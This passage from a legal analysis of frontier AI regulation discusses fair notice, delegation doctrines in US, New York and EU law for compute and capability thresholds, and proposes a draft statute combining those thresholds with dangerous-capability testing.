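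Regulators can still lose in court if they change their standards without warning. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside decisions against broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had not given them fair notice that brief indecency could violate its rules. A regulator that chose a new hacking test and then fined a developer for a model released a month earlier would have the same problem.

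Fair notice conflicts with the need for secret test questions. The ballot measure required the commission to publish its evaluations, and a court might have read that to include the questions. A better rule would have the commission publish the procedure, sample questions and the passing score but not the actual questions, as licensing boards often do for their exams.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul complained that New York's original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law solved part of this problem by letting developers write the thresholds. Developers have little basis for complaining that their own wording is vague, but if it is, the state may be unable to prove that they violated it. New York has a slightly better argument than California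 against a framework that consists of generalities, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires only a description of their approach.

EU law has a comparable principle of legal certainty, under which rules that impose burdens must be clear enough for people to know their obligations. Article 51 readily satisfies this principle for models above 10^25 FLOP and for models that have been designated. It is weakest for models below the compute threshold that are roughly as good as the leaders, because the duties may already apply but the provider has no figure to check against. The Commission could avoid the problem by designating such a model first and enforcing the duties only from then on.

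### How much a legislature can delegate

The US rule that Congress must give agencies an "intelligible principle" is unlikely to invalidate a well-drafted capability threshold. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it kept the existing test and upheld a broad delegation.

A greater danger is that a court will decide Congress never gave the agency the power it used. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2010, for example, the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, but a court deferred to the department. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), a court would decide for itself which reading was better, unless Congress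 had clearly told the department to define the term.

A federal law might cover any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If an agency announced that 2 x 10^25 FLOP was now enough to match such a model, a developer could challenge the figure unless the statute expressly let the agency set it.

Another doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical agency with the power to set "technical conditions" for frontier models. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test after a new kind of AI emerges that needs far less compute. A court could find that Congress had not clearly authorized the new test.

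Congress could fix this by listing the dangerous abilities and stating explicitly that the agency may identify them by compute, test scores or other evidence, and may switch between these measures. The FRONTIER Act falls short because it lets the Under Secretary raise the compute figure but apparently not replace compute with another measure. The capability definition that the Center for Data Innovation wants a federal body to write would need the same explicit backing to be binding.

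These federal doctrines do not limit state legislatures, but state constitutions have their own rules on delegation. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions because a health agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The ruling is relevant to New York's new AI office, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as having broad rule-making power that its Californian counterpart lacks. The office could probably specify how much detail a framework needs. But if it imposed one capability threshold on every developer, a court might object that the legislature had left the choice of threshold to the developers.

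Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets legislators delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law to the Commission, and requires them to define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power they delegate. In a 2012 case on border surveillance at sea, the Court of Justice held that rules requiring political choices are essential, so the legislature has to make them itself.

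The European Commission could probably use its power under Article 51 to add a benchmark score as a second basis for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities, because the score would only help identify what the legislators have already chosen to regulate. But the Commission could not use a fixed list of dangerous abilities in place of the comparison with "the most advanced" models. That would change which risks the Act covers, and Article 51 does not empower the Commission to rewrite the definitions in Article 3. To cover the distilled model reliably, the EU would probably have to amend the Act.

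### A draft that combines the methods

A legislature does not have to choose a single method. A statute could combine them in four provisions:

1. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, or spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI, must secure its test environments, test its models for listed dangerous abilities during and after training, and send the regulator the results.
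2. The statute describes each ability in words. The regulator publishes the test procedure and the score that counts as having the ability, and can change both by an expedited procedure.
3. A model that reaches the score needs outside testing and stronger security, whether or not the developer plans to release it.
4. The regulator can impose the same duties on any other model that reaches the score, after giving reasons and time to comply.

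This draft covers the flagship and the in-house model from the start of training. The developer of the weak model must secure and test it, but has little more to do if the model scores low. Company-wide spending matters because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, some dangers do not come from one large model. A thief could steal a training method, or many small models working together could pose a risk that none poses alone.

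A fifth provision could limit the most dangerous capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes limits on what a model can do from limits on risk, which combine the probability and severity of harm. A limit on risk lets a developer release a capable model if its safeguards are good enough, but estimates of risk are still very rough. The safest form for the provision is therefore an order against a named model, with written reasons and a prompt court hearing. The developer would know exactly what it may not do, and the regulator would have to defend its evidence.

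The draft is weakest for the distilled and fine-tuned models. Their developers are below both thresholds in the first provision, so the regulator has to find and test the models itself. It could start with the most popular open-weight models and with tips from researchers, but it would miss some. If a fine-tuned model's parameters are already public, even a quick designation might come too late.
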